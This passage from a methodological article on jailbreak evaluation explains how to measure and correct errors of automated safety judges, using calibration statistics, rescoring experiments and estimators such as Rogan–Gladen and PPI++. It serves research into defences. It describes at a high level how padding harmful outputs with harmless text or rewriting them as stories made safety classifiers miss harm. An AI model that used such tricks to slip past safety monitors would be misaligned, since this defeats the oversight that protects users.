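|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 139 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 |

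If 22% of defence B's 200 outputs are truly harmful, only 44 are available for estimating the judge's true positive rate. With that many, a rate of 80% can be estimated to within about 12 points. Estimating it to within 5 points would take roughly 1,100 randomly chosen outputs, or 4,900 if only 5% were harmful. If the judge's errors might differ between defences, each defence needs its own sample of this size. Several wordings of one request provide less information than the same number of unrelated requests.

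For J, the standard error combines the two rates:

SE = √( TPR(1 − TPR)/harmful outputs + FPR(1 − FPR)/harmless outputs )

In Wan's study, GPT-4o's J of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.69 to 0.91. The interval is that wide almost entirely because the study included only 48 harmful outputs.

### Testing one judge against another

Two judges that have scored the same calibration set can be compared with McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant outputs, where one judge matches the human label and the other does not. Mazeika and colleagues trained a second classifier for developers to use while tuning attacks, so that the main one stays unseen until the final test. On the human-labelled set, the second classifier made 51 errors and the main one 41, with 26 in common. Only the second was wrong on 25 outputs and only the main one on 15, which gives an exact p-value of 0.15. However,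 the paper also reports that the second classifier agreed with people 88.6% of the time, which implies about 68 errors. If 26 of those were still shared, the p-value would be below 0.001.

When harm is rare, harmless outputs dominate this test, as they do accuracy, so it is better to test harmful and harmless outputs separately. In Wan's study, Llama Guard raised 20 false alarms and GPT-4o raised 8. The paper does not report how many they shared, but the p-value is at most 0.04 whatever the overlap. Llama Guard missed 3 harmful outputs and GPT-4o missed 9, which gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.15, depending on the overlap. Llama Guard therefore clearly raises more false alarms on outputs like these, but its advantage in finding harm is less certain.

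### A check on 596 outputs

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared HarmBench's classifier with three small open models given a short grading prompt. The test used 596 outputs from HarmBench's validation set, with the majority label of three people as the reference. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, which imply that 270 outputs were harmful.

| Judge | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate | Youden's J |
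|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The smaller Qwen model had respectable precision but missed 254 of the 270 harmful outputs. Across all the outputs, the four judges would have given attack success rates from 3% to 53%, compared with 45% from human judgements. Gao also found that adding harmless text around a harmful output often changed the prompted judges' verdicts. The classifier resisted this, but not an attack that used its weights.

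The classifier's true positive rate is probably too high. Mazeika and colleagues built the validation set by pairing outputs that their classifier had flagged with outputs it had passed, so the set contains far more flagged outputs than a test of a strong defence would. If the classifier had flagged only 10% of the outputs that the sample came from, reweighting would lower its true positive rate to about 79% and its false positive rate to about 2%.

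Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over prompted judges, but Wei and colleagues found that prompted judges did better on 2,000 human-labelled outputs. Their five prompted models caught 86% to 89% of the harmful outputs with a precision of at least 0.96, while three classifiers caught 23% to 69%. Model size doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because one of the successful judges was Llama 3.1 8B, about as large as Gao's Qwen2.5-7B. The studies also tested different classifiers. Gao did not tune the grading prompt and acknowledges that its wording may account for some of the misses. Neither study shows which type of judge is better in general.

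### When people disagree

Human labels contain errors too. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports two rounds of labelling on the same 400 items, with 162 marked harmful in the first and 170 in the second. The totals were close, but kappa was only 0.50, so the two rounds often disagreed about individual items. Such labels might be good enough to estimate an overall rate, but they are a weak standard for testing a judge.

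Labelling errors distort results most when harm is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are harmful. A single labeller finds all 50 but also marks 2% of the harmless outputs as harmful, which adds 19. A perfect judge would then appear to catch only 50 of 69 harmful outputs, or 72%. A second labeller would expose most of these mistakes. Wan and colleagues relied on one labeller, so some of the 48 harmful labels used for the earlier table may be wrong.

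Agreement between people is a useful benchmark for the judge. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour towards users, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports 0.76 and 0.85 respectively, and the judge and the labellers found the same categories hardest. When people also disagree, changing the judge may help less than clarifying the criteria.

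Some disagreements come from what labellers know. Wan and colleagues point out that a programmer can tell whether code would work but may accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country. Other disagreements come from the style of an output. Under the labelling manual in *DoubtProbe* (2026), labellers ignore politeness and refusal phrases if the response still gives real help. Three experts also labelled 400 answers to harmless requests for that study, because a judge of over-refusal needs checking as well.

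With three or more labellers, the majority label is a reasonable reference. Two labellers can work independently and then discuss their disagreements. The evaluator should keep the original labels and calculate the judge's error rates twice, counting the disputed outputs first as harmful and then as harmless. If defence B leads A under only one of those counts, the comparison depends on how people separate harmful outputs from harmless ones.

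### The judge's prompt, version and temperature

A judge's measured error rates apply only to the exact set-up that produced them. Wei and colleagues tried three prompts, and the one that defined a jailbreak generally worked best. A shorter prompt without the definition missed more harm, and adding worked examples did not help overall.

The cutoff on a graded scale can matter as much as the prompt. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate outputs from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. With another prompt, which used a scale from 0 to 10, the cutoff hardly mattered because most scores were close to one end. Evaluators should choose the prompt and cutoff on one part of the labelled data and measure the judge's error rates on another.

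Companies can update a closed model without notice, as Ran's and Mazeika's teams warn. An open model with fixed weights avoids this. With a closed model, the evaluator should record the version and date, and run the calibration set again after any change.

Temperature zero is a sensible default for the judge, though it can be a poor choice for the model under test. The judge is a measuring instrument, so the evaluator doesn't need to reproduce the randomness of ordinary use. Wan's team ran its GPT-4o judges at temperature zero, with one call per output. This setting makes verdicts more repeatable, but a judge that misreads a certain kind of output will then misread it every time.

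Some judges read only the start of an output, such as the first 512 tokens in Gao's study, and miss any harm that comes later. Judges may also refuse to grade harmful text or give no clear verdict, as Llama 3.1 8B did on 6.2% of outputs in Wei's study. Dropping those ungraded outputs could favour one defence if more of them come from that defence, so the evaluator should decide in advance how to handle them, for instance by having people label them.

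## Rescoring the same outputs with different judges

Measuring a judge's errors takes a lot of human labelling. Rescoring takes less work and shows how far the results depend on the judge. Evaluators keep the attack prompts and stored outputs fixed, run a second judge on those outputs and recalculate the attack success rates. Since nothing else has changed, any change in the rates comes from the judge. Running the first judge twice shows how much of that change is noise. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), tested 11 language models as judges at temperature zero and found that the results of three of them changed by 3% to 6% between identical runs.

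Suppose that three more judges rescore the 400 outputs of defences A and B. All the numbers are invented.

| Judge | A's success rate (%) | B's success rate (%) | B's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Judge 2 | 42 | 34 | 8 |
| Judge 3 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Judge 4 | 21 | 25 | −4 |

Judge 2 raises both rates but does not change the gap. Judge 3 halves the gap, which matters to someone weighing B's benefit against its drawbacks. Only judge 4 reverses the ranking. A judge with the same error rates on both defences can shrink the gap but not reverse it, as long as its Youden's J is positive. Judge 4 must therefore have different error rates on A's outputs than on B's, unless it is worse than chance, it measures a different kind of harm, or the reversal is only noise.

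### The disagreement rate

The disagreement rate is the share of outputs on which two judges give different verdicts:

D = (b + c) / N

Here b is the number of outputs that only the first judge marks as harmful, c is the number that only the second marks, and N is the total. The two success rates differ by (b − c)/N, so disagreements in opposite directions cancel in this difference, although both kinds increase D.

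In another invented example, two judges each flag 44 of B's 200 outputs, but only 20 of these are the same. The success rate is 22% with either judge, yet they disagree on 48 outputs (24%), because each flags 24 that the other passes. The p-value for A against B could also change with the judge, because McNemar's test depends on which prompts each defence fails on.

Changing the judge can move a defence's success rate by at most D, the share of its outputs on which the two judges disagree. It can move the gap between two defences by at most the sum of their disagreement rates. Low disagreement therefore guarantees that the results change little, but they may also change little when disagreement is high.

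### Twenty-five kinds of attack

Garak is an open-source scanner that sends many kinds of attack to a model and reports a success rate for each. Rules that look for certain words or patterns make up 82% of its built-in judges. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 categories of attack against three models, then had the language model Grok-4.1 judge the same outputs.

The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of outputs in 22 categories, and on more than 50% in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading. Erez and colleagues describe rates above 50% as near-random, which doesn't fit Misleading, where the judges almost always gave opposite verdicts. The built-in rule matched the study's reference labels only 2% of the time in that category, and reversing its verdicts would have raised this to about 98%, so the rule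 may have been testing for the wrong thing.

The study measured the judges' accuracy against labels from a third language model, GPT-5.2. Averaged over the 22 categories with high disagreement, the built-in judges were 72% accurate and Grok-4.1 was 89% accurate. The first author labelled 200 outputs to check GPT-5.2 and agreed with it on 93%. If GPT-5.2 is wrong 7% of the time, each accuracy figure could shift by up to 7 points. In the worst case, the built-in judges would be at 79% and Grok-4.1 at 82%, so Grok-4.1 would still be narrowly ahead. With only 200 labels, however, GPT-5.2's error rate could be as high as 11%, which would reverse the order in the worst case. Such an extreme pattern of errors is unlikely, but GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 may well share some mistakes because both are language models.

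More than half of the 17-point difference comes from the three categories in which the rules did worst. Without them, the averages would be 81% and 88%. The built-in judges were more accurate than Grok-4.1 in four categories, so replacing every rule with a language model was not the best choice.

Erez and colleagues report that success rates can vary by up to "±33%" depending on the judge. For each category, they took the share of outputs on which Grok-4.1 and the reference disagreed, then added it to and subtracted it from the success rate. If the two disagreed on 33% of outputs and Grok-4.1 reported a success rate of 40%, the range would run from 7% to 73%. The reference's success rate must lie in that range, but it will usually be much closer to 40% because some disagreements cancel out. Unlike a confidence interval, the range would not get narrower if more prompts were tested.

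The study shows that an attack success rate can depend heavily on the judge. It did not compare defences, so it gives no direct evidence about whether a different judge would change their ranking.

### 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges against people on a larger scale. The team ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench behaviours, and had people rate 6,642 outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). It counted ratings of 3 and above as harmful. It then compared the verdicts of four judges with these human labels: HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

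For the main comparison, the team selected 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many results were close to that. HarmBench's classifier was right on about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the threshold did not help. On Llama's outputs, the probability that JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

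These figures describe an unusually hard set of outputs. Before any labelling, the team ran an automatic version of the StrongREJECT judge and kept only the outputs that it flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which most judges classify correctly. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 outputs are obvious refusals, and that a judge classifies all of those correctly but only half of the other 500, which are the flagged ones. Its accuracy would be 97.5% on all the outputs and 50% on the flagged ones. The selection also puts the four judges at a disadvantage, because one judge had already misclassified every harmless output in the set and judges tend to share mistakes. The labels can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, since nobody checked the outputs that it passed.

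Flagged outputs still deserve this attention because an attack success rate counts only them. Of the 6,642 outputs that StrongREJECT flagged, people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages, printing 78% harmful and 22% harmless.) The judge's precision was therefore poor on this mix of attacks and models, which included one attack that makes thousands of attempts.

As a remedy, the team proposes a smaller benchmark that keeps only the 41 behaviours on which judges did best. Judges average 70% accuracy on these, but that figure is probably too high because the team used the same labels to choose the behaviours and to measure accuracy. The smaller benchmark would also leave out the requests that are hardest to judge, some of which may be among the most important.

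### More attempts, more false alarms

Under best-of-K scoring, false alarms accumulate in the same way as real successes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, independently each time, a behaviour that the defence always handles safely has a 5% chance of counting as breached after 5 attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 400. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack, which randomly changes characters in a prompt, used up to 10,000 attempts. In practice, false alarms are not independent, since a judge may classify one behaviour's outputs correctly every time and another's wrongly almost every time. Even so, a longer search is more likely to include an output that the judge wrongly flags.

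In one of the study's examples, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks by the judge's scores, but the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack.

The team recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged output has a 22% chance of being truly harmful, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is 92%. This again assumes the outputs are independent, so the real figure is probably lower. People still need to read the outputs to confirm whether any are harmful.

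Some attacks use a judge's scores to improve their prompts. This may lead to prompts that elicit harmless text that the judge flags, so evaluators should score the final outputs with a different judge. They should do the same when developers used a judge to tune a defence, because the tuning may lead to harmful text that the judge passes.

### How a defence's style can mislead a judge

Defences change how a model writes as well as whether it complies. Safety training may lead it to open with an apology, and a system prompt may lead it to add warnings. If these features affect a judge's verdicts, the judge's error rates will differ between the two defences being compared.

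Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether apologies affect judges by adding an apologetic opening to outputs from a range of models. Each judge compared the original with the edited version and chose the safer one or a tie. A tie was always correct because the rest of the output, including any harmful content, was unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology. Most of the other judges also preferred that version, but Command R tended to prefer the original.

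The effect was much smaller when the judges compared outputs from two different models and only one model's outputs contained the apology, which shifted that model's win rate by at most 15 points. Swapping the order of the two outputs shifted it by up to 29 points, which is a good reason to have judges score outputs one at a time. The judges that agreed most with people were not necessarily the most resistant to such features. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024 making side-by-side comparisons, so the numbers don't carry over directly to current judges that give yes-or-no verdicts.

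In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested judges' yes-or-no verdicts. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs and had a language model rewrite each one as a list, a news report and a story. People gave at least 99% of the rewritten outputs the same labels as the originals. The table compares the original outputs with the stories.

| Judge | Harmful outputs missed, original (%) | Harmful outputs missed, story (%) | False alarms, original (%) | False alarms, story (%) |
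|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 10 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 18 |

HarmBench's classifier went from missing 6 of 50 outputs to missing 18. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of at most 0.02, however many outputs the classifier missed both times. WildGuard's rise from 1 missed output to 6 could be chance. Llama Guard 3 instead flagged slightly more of the stories.

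Such differences can make one of two equally safe defences look safer. Suppose that 30% of outputs are truly harmful under both defence A and defence B, but B's outputs read like stories. With the error rates in the table, HarmBench's classifier would report an attack success rate of about 42% for A (0.88 × 30 + 0.22 × 70) and 29% for B (0.64 × 30 + 0.14 × 70), so B would appear safer by 13 points. This is an extreme case, because no common defence turns every answer into a story.

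Adding harmless text can have an even stronger effect. When Eiras and colleagues placed harmless answers before and after each output, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful outputs. HarmBench's classifier still detected harmful outputs in that test, but its miss rate rose to 94% when the harmless text at the end was long enough. A defence that ends every answer with long safety advice might therefore look better than it is.

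Garbled text can cause errors in the other direction. Circuit Breakers, a defence that interrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, can make the model produce nonsense instead of a refusal, which a refusal-phrase rule would count as a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test this defence, but suggests that outputs from models that use it could make model judges less accurate too.

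Judges disagree about whether partial answers count as harmful. Some models respond to a disguised request with a working program that lacks the harmful part. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) found that four judges scored such programs differently, which changed success rates by a factor of two to four. If defence A either refuses or complies fully and defence B often produces partial answers, which one looks better could depend on how the judge defines harm.

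### Do rankings change?

In the few studies that rescored defences, the ranking mostly held among judges of a similar kind, but the attack success rates changed a great deal. The largest of these studies, *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), tested nine defences on 49 models with 100 harmful requests and many kinds of attack. It scored the outputs with three language models and with a rule that checks whether an answer opens with a refusal phrase. The table gives average attack success rates, in per cent, for seven of the ten conditions.

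| Defence | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Refusal-phrase rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt (Paraphrase) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 68 |
| Combining varied rewordings (Semantic SmoothLLM) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 69 |
| Having the model check itself (SelfDefense) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| Adding safety reminders (SelfReminder) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 33 |
| Adding random noise to the prompt (SmoothLLM) | 9 | 6 | 4 | 47 |
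| Blocking odd-looking text (PerplexityFilter) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 43 |
| No defence | 12 | 9 | 5 | 45 |

The three language-model judges ranked the defences in almost the same order, although the attack success rate they gave with no defence ranged from 5% to 12%. Under the refusal-phrase rule, the two best defences became the two worst, with success rates more than 20 percentage points higher than with no defence. Both defences reword the prompt before it reaches the tested model. The reversal may have occurred because the model then answered a milder question instead of refusing, which the rule counts as a successful attack.

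The language models agreed only moderately on individual outputs, with a kappa of 0.41 to 0.45. Their disagreements evidently did not shift the averages of particular defences enough to change their order. However, all three used the same grading prompt and counted only the top score of 10 as a success, so the table provides little evidence about judges that define harm differently. Several defences are also within a point or two of each other, and a comparison on one model with 100 prompts would be much less stable.

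Zhang and colleagues rescored the experiment in which an unrelated image made the defence ECSO look far more effective. They first replaced their judge with a larger model from the same family, and every McNemar comparison remained significant. A panel of four judges from different providers then gave very different success rates, but the rate was significantly lower with the image under every judge. This is unsurprising for such a large effect, which was 63 points on one model. However, changing the judge could not have revealed the unrealistic set-up behind this effect, in which ECSO received the original request.

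Rankings are less reliable when a judge favours or penalises certain models. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, compares how models rank under GPT-4o-mini with how they rank under the average of five judges. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.988 for how well the models defended themselves and 0.776 for how harmful their outputs were. One reason for the lower figure was that GPT-4o-mini rated the outputs of GPT models 7.9 points more harmful than the other judges did on average. If A and B run on models from different companies, a judge related to one of those models could therefore distort the measured difference between A and B. Human judges can also rank outputs similarly but give them different scores. Three experts put the outputs in a similar order for innovation, but their average scores were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25.

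The ranking of attacks can also depend on the judge. In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) scored attacks on an undefended Vicuna model with 19 judges. Success rates for PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, ranged from 2% to 98%. HarmBench's classifier gave PAIR 18% and GCG, which searches for a string to append, 67%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave PAIR 97% and GCG 46%. An evaluator who used a single judge to pick the strongest attack for testing A and B could therefore pick a weak one. The researchers also tested 29 defences, but they published only one score for each combination of defence and attack, so we can't tell from their results whether the ranking of defences would also change with the judge.

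The choice of judge matters much less when answers are easy to check than when the judge must decide whether a free-form answer is harmful. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines cybersecurity tests, including some that ask for a letter or a true-or-false answer. Two judges scored the same outputs from nine models on 22 tasks. They agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score differed between judges by more than 0.22 points.

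Success rates from different judges are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and attack. If one paper reports 5% for defence A and another reports 12% for defence B, the difference could come entirely from the judges, since the three language models used as judges in Shen and colleagues' study produced both figures from identical outputs. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of defensive training, rescored 3,200 outputs with five judge set-ups and compares results only when they come from the same judge. The researchers also repeated the check with random scores in place of the judges' to find out which of their statistics a judge could change at all. Evaluators could use the same control to check that a rescoring test can fail.

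### Panels and majority votes

Combining several judges can reduce error if the judges make different mistakes. A majority vote of three judges that are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but no better than one judge when they all make the same errors.

Real judges are somewhere in between. Erez and colleagues combined GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Grok-4.1 by majority vote. Individually, the three judges matched the reference on 85%, 82% and 89% of outputs. If their errors had been independent within each category of attack, the majority would have been right about 93% of the time. It was right 88% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone. In one category, the two weaker judges often outvoted Grok-4.1, and the majority was right only 64% of the time, compared with 79% for Grok-4.1.

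*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives more evidence of shared errors. Three of the four judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on outputs that all the other judges had got wrong. On several behaviours the judges were almost unanimous but usually wrong. StrongREJECT had already misjudged all the outputs in this test, so shared errors are probably more common among them than in an ordinary test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had better results with carefully chosen panels of judges, which agreed more with people and were less sensitive to features such as apologies, although even the best panels did not remove the problem.

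A panel of judges is therefore more useful for finding doubtful results than for settling them. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on a defence for multi-turn conversations, reports results separately for each judge because the judges agree only moderately on individual outputs. An evaluator comparing A and B could do the same, using different types of judge that all apply the same written definition of harm. The evaluator should name the main judge in advance, because picking the most favourable of four judges afterwards biases the result just as picking the best of four settings would.

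To test whether the gap depends on the judge, the evaluator can use the same prompt-by-prompt calculation as for a change of temperature. Counting how many judges favour B is a poor substitute, because judges that share errors don't provide independent evidence.

People should then label the outputs on which the judges disagree, because only these can make the judges' scores differ. In the earlier example, that would be 48 of B's outputs. They should also label a random sample of the 20 outputs that both judges flagged and the 132 that both passed, because labelling only the disputed outputs would miss every mistake the judges share.

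## Correcting success rates for judge error

An evaluator can use labelled outputs to measure how often a judge misses harm and how often it raises false alarms. The evaluator can then use those two error rates to estimate what the attack success rates would have been with a perfect judge. This correction can make a comparison of two defences less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between them and the evaluator assumes they are the same.

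### How errors change one success rate

If a is a defence's true attack success rate, the formula used earlier to compare judges gives the rate that a judge reports on average:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose a judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, it flags 9 of them and about 50 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 5.9% instead of 1%. If 600 are harmful, it flags 540 of them and 20 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 56% instead of 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is one third for this judge. Below that point the measured rate is too high, so strong defences tend to look worse than they are.

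### How errors change the gap

If a judge has the same error rates on both defences, it multiplies the gap between their success rates by J = TPR − FPR. The ranking doesn't change, but the test loses power. To detect a difference between true success rates of 30% and 20% with 80% power, an evaluator using separate prompts for each defence needs about 290 prompts per defence with a perfect judge. This rises to about 460 with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 5% (J = 0.8), and to about 1,090 with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10% (J = 0.5). Dividing the measured gap by J corrects its size but doesn't recover the lost power, because the standard error is also divided by J.

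Unequal error rates can create a gap where none exists, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of two systems that are each harmful half the time but score 46% and 60%. With a judge that is 80% accurate on both, those scores imply these error rates:

- first system: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- second system: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates the two effects. For defences A and B with true rates a and b, the formula becomes

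measured gap = J_A × (a − b) + (TPR_A − TPR_B) × b + (FPR_A − FPR_B) × (1 − b)

The first term is the true gap after shrinkage, and the other two come from differences between the defences in the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). When harm is rare, differences in FPR matter most. If B's true rate is 5%, a 2-point difference in FPR shifts the gap by 1.9 points, while a 20-point difference in TPR shifts it by only 1 point.

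Li looked for such differences in 20 pairs of coding agents, mostly successive versions, whose work could be checked by running tests. Three judges assessed each pair, giving 60 comparisons, and 32 of these had a detectable error from unequal treatment. In eight, the judge's verdicts alone indicated an improvement that the test results could not establish. The judges assessed code, not harmful text, so these frequencies may not apply to safety evaluations.

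A scorer's errors can distort comparisons between prompts even when its overall agreement with reference labels is high. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then followed up with neutral or insistent prompts. An automatic scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92% of 288 answers, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. Under the scorer's labels, the share of unsupported claims was 9.3 percentage points higher with one insistent prompt than with the neutral prompt, compared with 2.3 points under the reference labels. The reference labels came from another language model, so the study measures disagreement between two automatic raters rather than error against human judgements.

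### Working back to the true rate

Solving the first formula for a gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the running example, suppose that the judge has a TPR of 90% on A's outputs but only 65% on B's, perhaps because B's answers are wrapped in long safety advice. The FPR is 5% on both. (These rates are invented, like the rest of the example.) The corrected rates are

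- A: (0.30 − 0.05)/0.85 = 29.4%
- B: (0.22 − 0.05)/0.60 = 28.3%

B's lead falls from 8 points to 1.1. By Li's formula, 7.1 of the original 8 points came from the judge missing harmful outputs more often under B. If the evaluator had measured the judge's error rates only on A's outputs and used them for both defences, B's corrected rate would have been (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85, or 20.0%, and its lead would have grown to 9.4 points.

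The corrected rates are less certain than the raw ones, because the evaluator has to estimate the error rates too. Lee and colleagues use this approximate variance, with n test outputs, m₁ labelled harmful outputs and m₀ labelled harmless ones:

variance = [ ASR(1 − ASR)/n + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ] / J²

With 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled outputs for each defence, the standard error of the corrected success rate is 4.3 points for A and 6.0 for B. The standard error of the gap between them is about 5.7 points after allowing for the pairing of the test prompts, which gives a 95% interval from about −10 to 12 points. The labelled sample contributes half of the gap's variance. With only 20 labelled outputs of each kind per defence, the 95% interval would extend about 19 points either side of the estimate. Clustering of prompts by behaviour would widen all these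 intervals.

Crayton's correction had the same problem. For another insistent prompt, the effect was 11.3 points when measured with the scorer and 7.0 points with the reference labels. A Rogan–Gladen correction based on 48 labelled answers per prompt changed the scorer's estimate to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Crayton concluded that the corrected estimate was too uncertain to replace labelling the answers directly.

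The estimator can also give impossible results. If a judge with an FPR of 5% flags 3% of a defence's outputs, the corrected rate is negative, and evaluators usually report it as zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing and people confirmed 23 defects. When nothing is flagged, the formula cannot give a rate above zero for any judge with a positive J.

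The judge's error rates must also be for the same unit as the success rate. Error rates for single outputs can't be used to correct a best-of-5 success rate over behaviours, because false alarms accumulate over the five attempts. Instead, people should label all five outputs for a sample of behaviours, and the evaluator should use those labels to calculate error rates per behaviour.

### Why multiplying by precision is not enough

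Some recent papers recommend a simpler correction, which multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision. Gao advises authors to report this figure beside the raw one, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses it to compare attacks. The result is the share of outputs that are both flagged and harmful, which equals TPR × a. The correction removes false alarms but leaves out every harmful output the judge missed.

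For A, precision is 88%, and the correction gives 26.5%. For B, precision is 84% and the correction gives 18.4%. The gap is still 8 points, although almost all of it comes from missed harm. A complete correction needs a second term:

a = ASR × precision + (1 − ASR) × share of passed outputs that are harmful

Under B, 12.7% of the outputs that the judge passed are harmful. These harmful outputs make up 9.9% of all outputs, and adding them brings the total back to 28.3%. To estimate this term, people have to label some of the passed outputs.

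Gao acknowledges that the precision correction does not fix a low TPR. In that study, HarmBench's classifier missed little harm, and the correction changes its success rate from 53% to 44%, close to the 45% that people found. Qwen2.5-7B missed most of the harm, and the correction lowers its rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, further from the true rate. The automatic evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also erred mostly by missing harm, with 58 confirmed misses and 8 confirmed false alarms after a second, blind round of human labelling. A precision correction would account only for the false alarms.

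The precision correction can be useful for comparing two defences. If the judge's TPR is the same on both, the ratio of the precision-corrected rates equals the ratio of the true rates, even if the false positive rates differ. But checking that the TPRs are equal requires the same labels as a full correction.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from people's labels and uses the judge only to make the estimate more precise. PPI++ is a refined version that gives a weak judge less weight. With invented counts for defence B, it works like this:

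1. People label a random 50 of B's 200 outputs and find 15 harmful, or 30%.
2. The judge flags 12 of the same 50 outputs (24%), of which 10 are harmful.
3. The judge flags 32 of the other 150 outputs (21.3%).
4. The lower rate in the second group suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly more harm than the rest, so the evaluator lowers the human estimate by a fraction λ of the difference.

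estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled outputs − judge's rate on labelled outputs)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the value that minimises the variance. (This is a different team from the one behind *TeleAI-Safety*.) It is the unlabelled share of the outputs multiplied by the difference between the share of flagged outputs that are harmful and the share of passed outputs that are harmful. Here that is

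λ = 150/200 × (10/12 − 5/38) ≈ 0.53

The estimate is therefore 30 + 0.53 × (21.3 − 24), or 28.6%. Its standard error is 5.3 points, compared with 6.5 for the human labels alone. Labelling another 24 outputs by hand would reduce the standard error by about as much.

The evaluator does not need to assume that the judge has the same error rates on A and B. If the judge misses a third of B's harmful outputs, it does so among both the labelled and the unlabelled outputs, and the error cancels in the subtraction. If the judge is no better than chance, λ is about zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would instead divide by a J near zero, which greatly magnifies small errors.

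This protection depends on choosing the outputs to label at random. If people label flagged and passed outputs as separate groups, the evaluator has to reweight them first, as with the judge's error rates. Each defence also needs its own labels. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a PPI++ estimate for B based on A's labels is unbiased only if λ = 1/J, even when the judge has identical error rates on both. With that value, PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator and is just as unstable when J is small.

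To compare defences A and B, people should label both defences' outputs on the same prompts. The evaluator then replaces each label in the formula with the difference between A's and B's labels on that prompt, and does the same with the judge's verdicts. The verdicts often add less precision to an estimate of the gap between two success rates than to an estimate of a single rate. Li shows that if the true outcomes under two systems have a correlation of 0.6 and the judge's errors are unrelated, the extra precision for the gap is 40% of that for a single rate. This assumes equal error rates and similar variances. In Li's coding data, adding the judge's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval for the gap by 5%, about as much as labelling 9 more tasks.

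### One interval for both kinds of uncertainty

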